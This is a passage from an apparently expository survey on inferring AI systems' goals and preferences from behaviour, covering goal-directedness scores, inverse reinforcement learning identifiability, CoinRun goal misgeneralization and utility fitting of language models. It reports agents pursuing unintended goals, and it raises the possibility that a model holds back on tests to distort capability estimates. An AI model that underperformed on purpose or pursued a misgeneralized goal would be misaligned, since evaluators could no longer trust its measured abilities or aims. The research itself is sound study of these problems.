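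Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If it only ever meets one kind of cheese, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer one. The mouse's moves affect its hunger only through the cheese, so its MEG for ending its hunger can never be higher than its MEG for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an observer doesn't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. But it also means that the score can't distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

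The last objection is that MEG models a single system in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, both the other mouse and the analyst have to work out whether it is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the diagram of causes contains a loop, and the calculation assumes there are none. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An analyst can avoid the loop by treating one mouse's behavior as a fixed part of the other's environment, but the resulting score applies only as long as that behavior stays the same.

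Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that scores of it measure only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather study behavior in realistic simulations with several agents. Their conclusion partly agrees with earlier work, since Orseau and colleagues already called their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues say that their score depends on the choice of variables. A measure of fit can still be useful for prediction if the analyst says which goals and variables were allowed.

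### Separating effort from ability

A system may also miss a goal because it can't reach it. Suppose a mouse's nose is right 80 percent of the time and the mouse always follows it. If an analyst records only the cheese's location, this mouse gets an MEG of 0.19. A mouse with a perfect nose that wanders off one time in five gets the same score, although only the first mouse is doing all it can.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, adjust for this. Their score is

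GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given the system's abilities − random performance).

With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, random movement earns 0 on average and both mice earn 0.6. The mouse with the poor nose could not have earned more than 0.6, so its score is 1. The other could have earned 1, so its score is 0.6. A mouse with a perfect nose that runs away four times out of five scores −0.6, so this measure also distinguishes pursuit from avoidance.

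To estimate a language model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues split a larger task into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of about 10 percent each time. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated a single block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimeters. If the simulated builder averages 16 and the model manages 15.6, the model scores 0.6, its share of the simulated builder's gain over random choice.

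"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. No model clearly made full use of its abilities when it had to gather information, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step toward building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but the model still fell well short of what it could do.

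The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, and in mostly the same order in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait of a model, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the adjustment could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. In those cases the best possible performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. That is reasonable, since the test offers no chance to show effort. The adjustment doesn't address interaction between agents. It doesn't address the level of detail either, because the researchers state the goal in the prompt and never ask whether the model is pursuing a broader or narrower one.

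The method also assumes that a model tries harder on the small tests than on the full task. Everitt and colleagues argue that if this were false, the models in their experiments would have seemed to use all their abilities. But a model that held back equally on both would appear to have little ability and full commitment. A model that scores low on building towers may be pursuing other aims instead, such as keeping answers short and finishing quickly, which its developers may have trained it to do.

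*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent may keep failing because it lacks the ability, not the goal. The study therefore tested a language model agent's abilities before varying its environment. Changes that kept the task equally difficult had little effect on the agent's behavior, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals did affect it.

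## Testing an ascribed objective in new situations

Objectives that lead to the same behavior in one environment often lead to different behavior in another. In the earlier corridor example, the cell rewards (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0.9, −5) both lead to cell 1, but with cell 1 closed, the first leads to cell 3 and the second to cell 2.

Any one change to the situation distinguishes only some objectives. Suppose that a system gets a reward of 1 each time it presses left, wherever that takes it. If cell 1 is closed off, it stands in cell 2 and pushes against the wall, as would a system with rewards (1, 0.9, −5) for the three cells. Swapping the controls instead, so that the left button moves the system right, distinguishes the two. The system with rewards for cells then presses right and reaches cell 1, while the other keeps pressing left and ends up in cell 3.

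The system also has to know about the change. A system that hadn't noticed the swapped controls would also keep pressing left, whatever its reward was, so an unexpected result may be due to ignorance rather than an unexpected goal.

### Choosing environments to narrow down the reward

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer can learn about a system's reward function by choosing the environments it acts in. They assume that the system is perfectly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. They treat two reward functions as expressing the same incentives if both lead to the same optimal behavior in every possible environment. Such functions differ only by a constant added to every reward or a positive factor multiplying all of them. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, which they call representational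 unidentifiability. Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity between reward functions that would lead to different behavior in some environment the observer hasn't tried yet.

To set the representational kind aside, we can rescale every reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, (1, 0.9, −5) becomes (1, 0.983, 0). The rewards compatible with LLL then fall into two families: (1, x, 0), with x from 0 to 1, and (1, 0, y), with y from 0 to 0.9. Closing off cell 1 shows which family is right, and we then only need to find x or y.

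Amin and Singh find x by offering the system gambles. Suppose the system stayed in cell 2, so that cell 1 is its best cell and cell 3 its worst, and x is the value of cell 2 on a scale where cell 3 is 0 and cell 1 is 1. The observer builds an environment where one button keeps the system in cell 2 and the other sends it permanently to cell 1 or cell 3, each with probability 1/2. A system with x = 0.983 stays. It also stays when the chance of reaching cell 1 is 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 or 31/32, but it gambles when the chance is 63/64. After these six environments, the observer knows that x is between 0.969 and 0.984.

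The same procedure works for any number of states. Comparing states in pairs, with many pairs in each environment, finds the best and the worst. Each remaining state can then be compared with its own gamble between those two, all in the same environment. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough.

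This requires an observer who can change the environment in any way. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only add walls. In one of their mazes, a system takes the shortest route to location x, and the observer can't tell whether another location y on the way also has a reward. If the system goes to y in a maze where x is 11 steps away and y only 4, then y has a reward. If it also stays there for good and its discount factor is 0.9, the reward at y must be at least 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, of the reward at x.

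The experiments used 10 × 10 grids where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings gave some square a reward that was wrong by more than 5. One procedure chose each maze from ten random candidates, always picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most possible rewards. This reduced the largest error to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two procedures that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, which the selective procedure had reached after 16.

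A constant reward fits any behavior, so no experiment can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward only if the system isn't indifferent to everything. An observer has to assume that it isn't, however many mazes they test it in.

### When two environments are enough

For a soft-optimal system, which chooses better actions more often, much less is needed, because its choices also show how much better one action is. In the corridor with a noise level of 1, the logarithm of the odds of going left from cell s is

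f(s, left) − f(s, right) + 0.9 [v(cell to the left) − v(cell to the right)],

where f is the reward for a move and v the value of being in a cell. (At a wall, the cell on that side is the one the system is already in.) One environment shows only the total, so the observer can't separate the immediate rewards from the value of what comes next.

Now suppose someone closes off every cell from its neighbors. Both moves then lead back to the same cell, so the part in brackets is 0 and the log odds equal the difference in immediate reward. Subtracting this difference from the log odds in the open corridor gives the differences between the values of the cells. Together, the two environments determine all six rewards up to a constant.

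For example, the earlier system that goes left three times out of four could have the logarithms of its action probabilities as rewards, or it could stay in cell 1 only for the sake of what comes next. If cell 1 were closed, it would still go left three times out of four under the logarithmic rewards, but if it had stayed only for what comes next, it would push right about 2,700 times for every push left.

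Cao and colleagues proved that two environments, or two discount factors, fix a soft-optimal system's reward up to a constant if they satisfy a condition that they call value-distinguishing. Their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can check easily. The unknowns are the values of the n states in each environment, 2n numbers in all. Since both environments share one reward function, each state and action gives one linear equation linking these numbers. The reward is identifiable if and only if the equations leave a single degree of freedom, or, in terms of matrices, if the matrix

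[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ], stacked for all actions a,

has rank 2n − 1. Here Tⁱₐ contains the transition probabilities for action a in environment i, and γᵢ is the discount factor there. The remaining degree of freedom is the constant that nobody can determine.

Some changes to the environment leave the reward ambiguous. If the only change is a wall between cells 1 and 2, the rank is 4, not the required 5. The moves into and out of cell 3 are the same as before, so shaping the reward with a potential on cell 3 doesn't change the optimal behavior in either environment. Adding an environment with a wall between cells 2 and 3 removes this ambiguity.

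A change in the discount factor alone is enough if the states are linked in the way that lets a single soft-optimal policy identify rewards that depend only on cells. The corridor meets this condition, but the ring of four cells doesn't. In practice, the size of the change matters because the calculation divides by the difference between the discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it multiplies any error in the estimated odds by about 100, and with 0.9 and 0.5 by only 2.5.

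Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid of 100 squares where the system sometimes landed on a random neighboring square. They could recover the reward up to a constant by observing the system's behavior with the chance of a random move set to 20 percent and to 40 percent, or by observing it under two different discount factors.

An observer can't identify some rewards, however many environments they try. If the weather in the corridor changes by itself, a bonus of 5 for every rainy day has no effect on what the system does, since the system can't make it rain. Rolland and colleagues prove in general that the reward isn't identifiable if some part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the system's actions. This is common in economics, where firms react to prices and demand that they don't control.

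An observer who only wants to predict behavior may not need the full reward. According to Rolland and colleagues, the rewards compatible with a system's behavior in the observed environments all give the right policy in a new environment exactly when observing the system there would rule out none of them. In a grid with wind, they never recovered the reward, but after observing the system under four distributions of wind, they could predict its policy under any other. Similarly, in a model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity, observing the firm at two levels of randomness did not determine its reward but was enough to predict its policy at a third, much higher level. When they restricted the firm's reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could identify it exactly.

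### What the method assumes about optimality

All of these results assume that the system has the same reward function in every environment and is optimal, or soft-optimal with a known amount of noise, in each. The rewards in Rolland and colleagues' theorems depend on the state and the action, so pressing left has the same immediate reward whether or not there is a wall. If rewards may also depend on where each step ends, the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues applies, and the observer can't guarantee anything about moves whose results have changed. The method fails altogether if the system makes different mistakes in different environments, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out.

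With more than one environment, data can contradict the assumption of optimality. The open corridor alone provides three log odds, and we can always find six rewards that match them. The open and closed corridors together provide six log odds, but the rewards have only five free numbers once we ignore the constant. Optimal behavior must therefore satisfy one equation, in which the change in the log odds of cell 2 between the two environments equals the sum of the changes in cells 1 and 3.

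Suppose the system goes left three times out of four in every open cell and half the time in every closed one. The log odds have changed by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in each cell, but in cell 2 they should have changed by 2.2, so no reward of this kind makes the system soft-optimal in both environments. Each further environment adds three log odds to explain but no new rewards to adjust, so the claim that one reward explains the behavior in all of them rules out more and more possible behaviors.

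A failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The system may have planned badly or acted more randomly in one environment, or not understood that the walls had moved. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the soft-optimal model. They prove that their results hold for a wider class of random choice rules, but leave open whether any of these describes people better.

### Recombining beliefs and stakes

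Psychologists have a similar test for the claim that people combine a prior with evidence and costs. In 2009 the vision scientists Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian pointed out that someone might respond optimally without representing a prior, because they could have learned the best response to each stimulus by trial and error. To check for this, the experimenter trains people on some combinations of priors and costs and then tests them on a new combination. People who represent priors and costs separately should do well immediately, while people who have memorized responses should have to start learning again.

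Suppose the system in the corridor, whose lamp is right 80 percent of the time, has learned to always go left when the reward is on the left 90 percent of the time and both kinds of miss are equally bad. It has also learned to always go right when the sides are equally likely but missing a reward on the right is nine times as bad. In a new situation, the reward is on the left 90 percent of the time and missing one on the right is nine times as bad. Always going left and always going right each have an expected loss of 0.9, while following the lamp has an expected loss of 0.36. A system that knows the prior, the losses and the lamp's reliability can work this out before its first trip in the new situation.

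A prior inferred from one task can also be tested in a different one. In 2013 Neil Houlsby and colleagues published a method called cognitive tomography and used it to infer people's priors over faces. In one task people judged how familiar faces looked, and in the other they picked the odd one out. The priors were complicated and differed greatly from person to person, but each person's prior was much the same in both tasks. A prior inferred from one task predicted that person's choices in the other, including choices about faces that hadn't been used to infer it. There would be no reason to expect this if the prior merely restated the person's answers in one task.

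Hansem Sohn and Mehrdad Jazayeri (2021) tested whether people keep track of priors and costs separately, using the fact that different pairs of priors and costs can have the same optimal policy. An experimenter can switch from one such pair to another without changing what people should do. In the lamp example, following the lamp is optimal when the chances and costs are equal, and also when the left has a 90 percent chance and missing the right is nine times as costly as missing the left. After the switch, someone who has only learned to follow the lamp can carry on as before, but someone who tracks the prior and the cost separately has to update both, and will go left too often for a while if they update the prior faster.

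Bayesian models had been a standard explanation of how people judge time intervals and how they adapt their movements to rotated visual feedback, but this test supported the Bayesian account only in the timing task. How well a Bayesian model fits behavior in one setting therefore doesn't show whether people represent priors and costs, and the answer may differ between tasks.

### Trained agents that pursue the wrong goal

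The best-known test of this kind on a trained AI system used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then tested the agents with the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

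Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it seems to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They connect it to experimental unidentifiability, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level required the same behavior in every training level. When they placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, agents pursued it far more often.

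"Going to the end" was also ambiguous, since it could mean heading for the wall or simply continuing to move right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going. This rules out the wall as its destination.

The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave much higher estimates near the end of the level across 950 images, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, its estimates were highest just in front of the wall. The critic trains the part that chooses actions, yet the agent's actions did not favor the positions the critic valued most. An observer would therefore infer a different objective from the agent's moves than from its value estimates.

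To separate goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. They scored how well each description predicted paths on a grid, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A path to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as an agent's and 30 as a device's. A path that wandered at random after the starting point changed scored 72 as an agent's and 69 as a device's, so it looked slightly more like a device's. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

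Later work has found several ways to reduce the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports that an agent generalized correctly when it kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards. This test was easier than the original, in which agents never saw such levels before being tested. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimize an agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score. It also checks whether agents with low scores were just incompetent. In two of its environments, every method produced agents that did well on levels where the intended and unintended goals agree. Their scores for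 the unintended goal on the other levels suggested that they failed there because they pursued it.

These experiments show that an agent may learn an unintended goal, but not which one. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, which looks like a preference for color over shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that across 108 agents, shape usually mattered more than color, and some shapes mattered more than others. A result from one pair of objects is therefore a poor guide to results from other pairs.

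Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and color in small mazes. They trained 12 agents on one goal and 96 on one goal and then another. They then offered each agent every pair of 24 objects (276 pairs), including objects with shapes and a color that it had never seen. They ran 100 episodes per pair and counted how often the agent reached each object first. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, so an agent could have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

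To test this, they gave each object a score and assumed that an agent's odds of choosing one object over another depend exponentially on the difference in their scores. They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the misses were probably near ties, where 100 episodes are too few to show which object the agent prefers. Claims of this kind are informative because 24 scores can't reproduce every possible set of 276 preferences, and the predictions were tested on choices that hadn't been used to fit the scores.

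An agent's training history also mattered. Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first, even when the later training didn't reward them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the new features, so reversing the order of training could produce quite different preferences. Brown and Young built a model with a few hidden variables that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, and they report that it also works for kinds of training it wasn't fitted to. The agents were small networks in a toy setting, but unlike a rationalization built afterward, the model makes predictions before anyone sees the behavior.

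### What competence in many situations implies

One can also take a system's goal as known and ask what the system must have learned to pursue it well in many situations. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any system whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If its decisions are optimal, the model is exact.

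In the lamp example, suppose an experimenter can set the probability p that the reward is on the left and tells the system its value. If the lamp is right 80 percent of the time and the stakes are equal on both sides, an optimal system follows the lamp when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise always goes to the likelier side. Someone who doesn't know how reliable the lamp is can work it out from the value of p at which the system stops following it. A system that switches at 0.8 acts as though the lamp is right 80 percent of the time, and if the lamp were less reliable, the system would do worse than it could for some values of p. If we allow the system's expected loss to exceed the minimum by up to 0.05, the switch may come anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85, so the estimate of the lamp's reliability is off by at most 0.05.

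Changing p can even separate beliefs from stakes, which testing a single value of p could not do. A system for which missing a reward on the right is four times as bad follows the lamp when p is between 0.5 and 0.94. The odds at the upper limit are 16 times those at the lower limit, as they are for the system with equal stakes. That ratio depends only on the lamp's reliability, while the positions of the limits also depend on the stakes. The experimenter can therefore infer both the system's belief about the lamp and its stakes, as long as the system believes what it is told about p.

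In the theorem, as in this example, the system's decisions don't affect the parts of the world that matter to its goal. Going left doesn't move the reward. Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, extended the idea in 2025 to systems that act over many steps. They consider environments with finitely many states, where the system can observe every state and get from any state to any other. If a system can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, an observer can use its policy alone to estimate the probabilities of moving between states. The estimates become more accurate as the system becomes more reliable and the goals longer. A system that pursues only immediate goals needn't have learned those probabilities.

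One method gives the system goals that require it to predict its own results. For example, an attempt to go right on a certain floor might end in a slip one time in ten. The observer picks a number k and asks the system to commit, before making 100 attempts, either to slipping at most k times or to slipping more than k times. The system succeeds if its prediction comes true. An optimal system commits to "more than k" when k is 9 or less and to "at most k" when k is 10 or more, because the median number of slips is 10. If the system switches at 10, the observer can conclude that it acts as though the chance of a slip is between about 9.6 and 10.6 percent.

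These theorems concern information that an observer can extract from a system's behavior. They are sometimes summarized as showing that capable systems must have a model of the world inside them, but a huge table listing the right response to every value of p or k would contain the same information, even if no part of the system worked out consequences. The theorems also don't identify what a system pursues. The experimenter supplies the goal and assumes that the system pursues it competently, an assumption that was in doubt with the CoinRun agents.

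### What behavior in one environment leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an observer who has watched a system in only one environment can predict its decisions after something changes. They assume that the system maximizes a known measure of success and is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the observed environment are correct.

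In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients either have good blood pressure or not, and the AI knows exactly how often patients of each kind recover. The numbers for every five patients are as follows.

| Blood pressure | Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor | 3 | 1 | 1 |

B is the better treatment here. Now suppose the AI advises people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nothing changes for the two patients who would have had it anyway, but nobody has seen how the other three respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. The AI may believe that none of the three would recover with A and two would with B, in which case it still prefers B. Or it may believe that all three would recover with A and none with B, in which case it prefers A. Both beliefs are consistent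 with everything the AI has seen and everything the observer has seen it do.

The observer can still put limits on the AI's preference. The two familiar patients give B an advantage of 0.2 in recovery rate, and the three others could shift that by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. Before seeing any data, the observer could only have said that it was between −1 and 1. The observer has therefore learned something from the behavior, but not enough to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

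Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision, and call a system that meets it weakly predictable. When the AI doesn't have any other information about the patient, the condition is

P(z) × (advantage of B among patients with z) > 1 − P(z),

where z is the situation that the change imposes on everyone and P(z) is how common it was before. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side 0.6. With the same recovery rates, more than two-thirds of patients would have to have good blood pressure already before the observer could be sure that the AI won't choose A. If the condition fails, there is always some set of beliefs, consistent with the data, that would lead the AI to make the other choice. A system is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

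Predicting an AI's behavior in a new situation takes more than knowing its goal. CoinRun agents behaved unexpectedly because training hadn't determined what they pursued, but the medical AI is unpredictable even though its goal is known and its beliefs about its training environment are all correct. Bellot and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, an observer can't infer from behavior alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

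The theorems about competence seem to allow more prediction, but they also require more evidence. If the medical AI chose well both for patients who take the drug and for those who don't, its beliefs about the drug's effect would have to be roughly right, and an observer could predict its choices. But the observer can't know that it chooses well for patients who take the drug without testing it on them or having some other reason to trust it. Someone who has tested a system in a hundred situations can therefore use its competence to infer its beliefs about those situations, but needs a further assumption to predict what it will do in the next one. For the medical AI, the assumption might be that the three unfamiliar patients would respond to each treatment like the two familiar ones. B would then be the better treatment for everyone, and a doctor could check the assumption by giving the drug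 to a few patients.

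## What can be said about the goals of trained language models

Researchers have asked language models many questions about which of two outcomes they prefer, to work out what the models value. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they repeated it with the options swapped.

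They then fitted two numbers to each outcome, an average utility μ and a variance σ². In this model, the utility of each option varies at random around its average, and the language model picks whichever option is higher at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 1, the language model picks the better option 76 percent of the time. If both variances are 4, it does so 64 percent of the time.

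### Why a good fit is not automatic

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and 1,000 fitted numbers can't reproduce every possible pattern of choices between them. In the fitted model, which option in a pair wins more often depends only on the two options' averages, so the model implies a single ranking of all 500 outcomes. There are about 2³⁷⁶⁷ possible rankings but 2¹²⁴⁷⁵⁰ ways to pick a winner from every pair, so the claim that a ranking exists rules out almost all possible patterns of choices.

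A system that chose between each pair of outcomes by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences in less than 1 percent of triples in the largest models. They also tested the fitted utilities on pairs they hadn't used for fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

A good fit is weak evidence about goals. A program that always picks the option with the more cheerful wording would also rank all 500 outcomes without circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran tests that require more than a consistent ranking. In one test, a lottery with a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. Larger models came closer to meeting this condition.

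Another test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. Suppose the first starting state leads to the good ending 70 percent of the time and the second does so 20 percent of the time. If the endings have utilities of 1 and 0, the starting states must have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2, so the utilities of the two endings determine the other two. Larger models came closer to this pattern too. The fit stayed poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, which shows that the test could fail.

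The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This tests the fitted utilities on a different kind of answer, but the answer is still what a model writes when asked for its preference.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether utilities fitted to a model's choices predict anything besides its choices. It fitted utilities for 28 combinations of a model and a type of outcome, and every fit predicted more than 85 percent of held-out choices. It then gave the models tasks and promised them an outcome if they succeeded. Two versions of each prompt differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Judges who didn't know which version had produced which result compared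 8,400 pairs of results. Promising a preferred outcome did not improve the work. The models may already have been doing their best, or they may not have believed the promise, but the result counts against reading the fitted utilities as goals the models work toward.

### Changes in wording and order

A utility that changed with a question's punctuation would be a poor candidate for a goal. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the spelling, phrasing and option labels, and put the questions in the middle of long software engineering tasks. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the average utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

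Over such a wide range of outcomes, a strong correlation mainly shows that an asteroid impact stays near the bottom and a large fall in poverty near the top. It can hide changes among outcomes that a model values almost equally, and some of the paper's most striking results depend on such outcomes. For example, GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. Exchange rates like this come from fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(difference in b / a). A difference of 0.23 in b gives a rate of about 1.3 if a is 1, but 10 if a is 0.1. So when utility hardly rises with the number of lives, a slight preference for one country's name can look like a tenfold difference in how much the model values its people.

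A critic reworded the question and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions in both models. One of the researchers replied that the new wording described different states of the world, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. He added that letting a model reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

The order of the options also matters. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. They point out that averaging over both orders, which turns these answers into a 50–50 split, made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

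The improvement alone is weak evidence, because averaging would also help if the model sometimes answered "A" regardless of the options. The car example is better evidence, since the order mattered only when the options were close in value. Raising the amount in small steps would test the idea further. A model that is exactly indifferent at $3,000 should choose the money at $3,100. If it kept answering "A" in both orders up to $5,000, it would have no preference over a wide range, and no single pair of utilities would represent that well.

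*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) interprets order effects differently. It holds that a model whose choice flips with the order of the options is responding to the form of the question and has expressed no preference. In its experiments, 30 models chose between a short-term and a long-term option. In some conditions, certain models chose the same option in both orders less than 10 percent of the time. The instability was concentrated at time horizons where choosing takes some reasoning. We would expect this whether the models valued the options almost equally or couldn't work out which was better.

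*GYROval* (2026) reviews this literature. It reports that one group found models' survey answers looked almost random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, while another found answers fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values inferred from models' short and long answers, and found that their agreement depended on how many arguments the long answers contained. These findings don't make fitted utilities meaningless, but a claim based on fitted utilities should name the kinds of question it covers.

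### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a single ranking can explain a language model's preferences. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. The paper argues that if each outcome has one fixed score plus random noise, the model must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. It measures how far real choices fall short of this minimum and compares the shortfall with what chance would produce. It reports that circular preferences remain when the prompt and the order of the options stay the same, and that several rankings predict the choices better than one.

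The 80 percent rule holds if the noise is the same for every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues let it differ. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The model then picks B over C almost every time, but A over C only 58 percent of the time. This breaks the rule even though the averages rank A above B and B above C. Refuting Mazeika and colleagues' model would require a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time.

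The claim that a model has several preference rankings also becomes weaker as the number of rankings grows. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random, A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that some collection of rankings can produce any pattern of majority choices. The claim that a model has some number of rankings therefore rules out none of these patterns unless the number is small. Evidence for the claim has to come from choices that the researchers didn't use to fit the rankings.

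### Tests from economics

Economists' tests of revealed preference need only a model's purchases, not its stated preferences. Afriat proposed measuring how serious a contradiction between purchases is by how far the budgets must shrink before it disappears. The shopper who bought pears on Monday and apples on Tuesday could have had Tuesday's apples on Monday for half her money. Her contradiction disappears once her budget shrinks to just under half, so her score is 0.5. A shopper who never contradicts herself scores 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that a shopper can also score 1 despite a contradiction, if the alternative cost exactly as much as the purchase.

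*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) computed this score from 25 budget decisions in each of several domains. GPT's decisions were largely consistent, but the scores were sensitive to how the researchers worded the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes a similar view of later work, describing the tests as useful because they turn vague claims into falsifiable ones, but with results that depend on the prompt, the model and its version, and the domain.

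A model can also get a perfect score on a consistency test by following a simple rule, such as always spending half its money on each of two goods. Its choices are consistent because they are the best ones for anyone whose utility is the product of the two amounts. *Revealed Rationality* suggests assigning the model a fixed role within each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that role, because a model may have different preferences in different roles. It also proposes using consistency as a training signal. A model trained this way would pass because of the training, so its score would be weaker evidence about whether it had coherent aims to begin with.

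When a model chooses under uncertainty, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) estimates a language model's beliefs, utilities and sensitivity from such choices, where sensitivity measures how reliably the model picks the option with the highest expected utility. The choices determine the sensitivity well but provide only weak information about the beliefs and utilities. This makes it possible to compare how closely a model follows expected utility under different conditions without knowing its beliefs or utilities.

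### Rewards recovered from fine-tuned models

Developers often adjust a trained language model by reinforcement learning, and inverse reinforcement learning can then try to recover the reward from the results. As with any policy, some reward always fits. Suppose the training maximizes reward minus β times a standard penalty for drifting away from the original model. At the optimum, the reward for an output equals

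β × ln(new probability / old probability),

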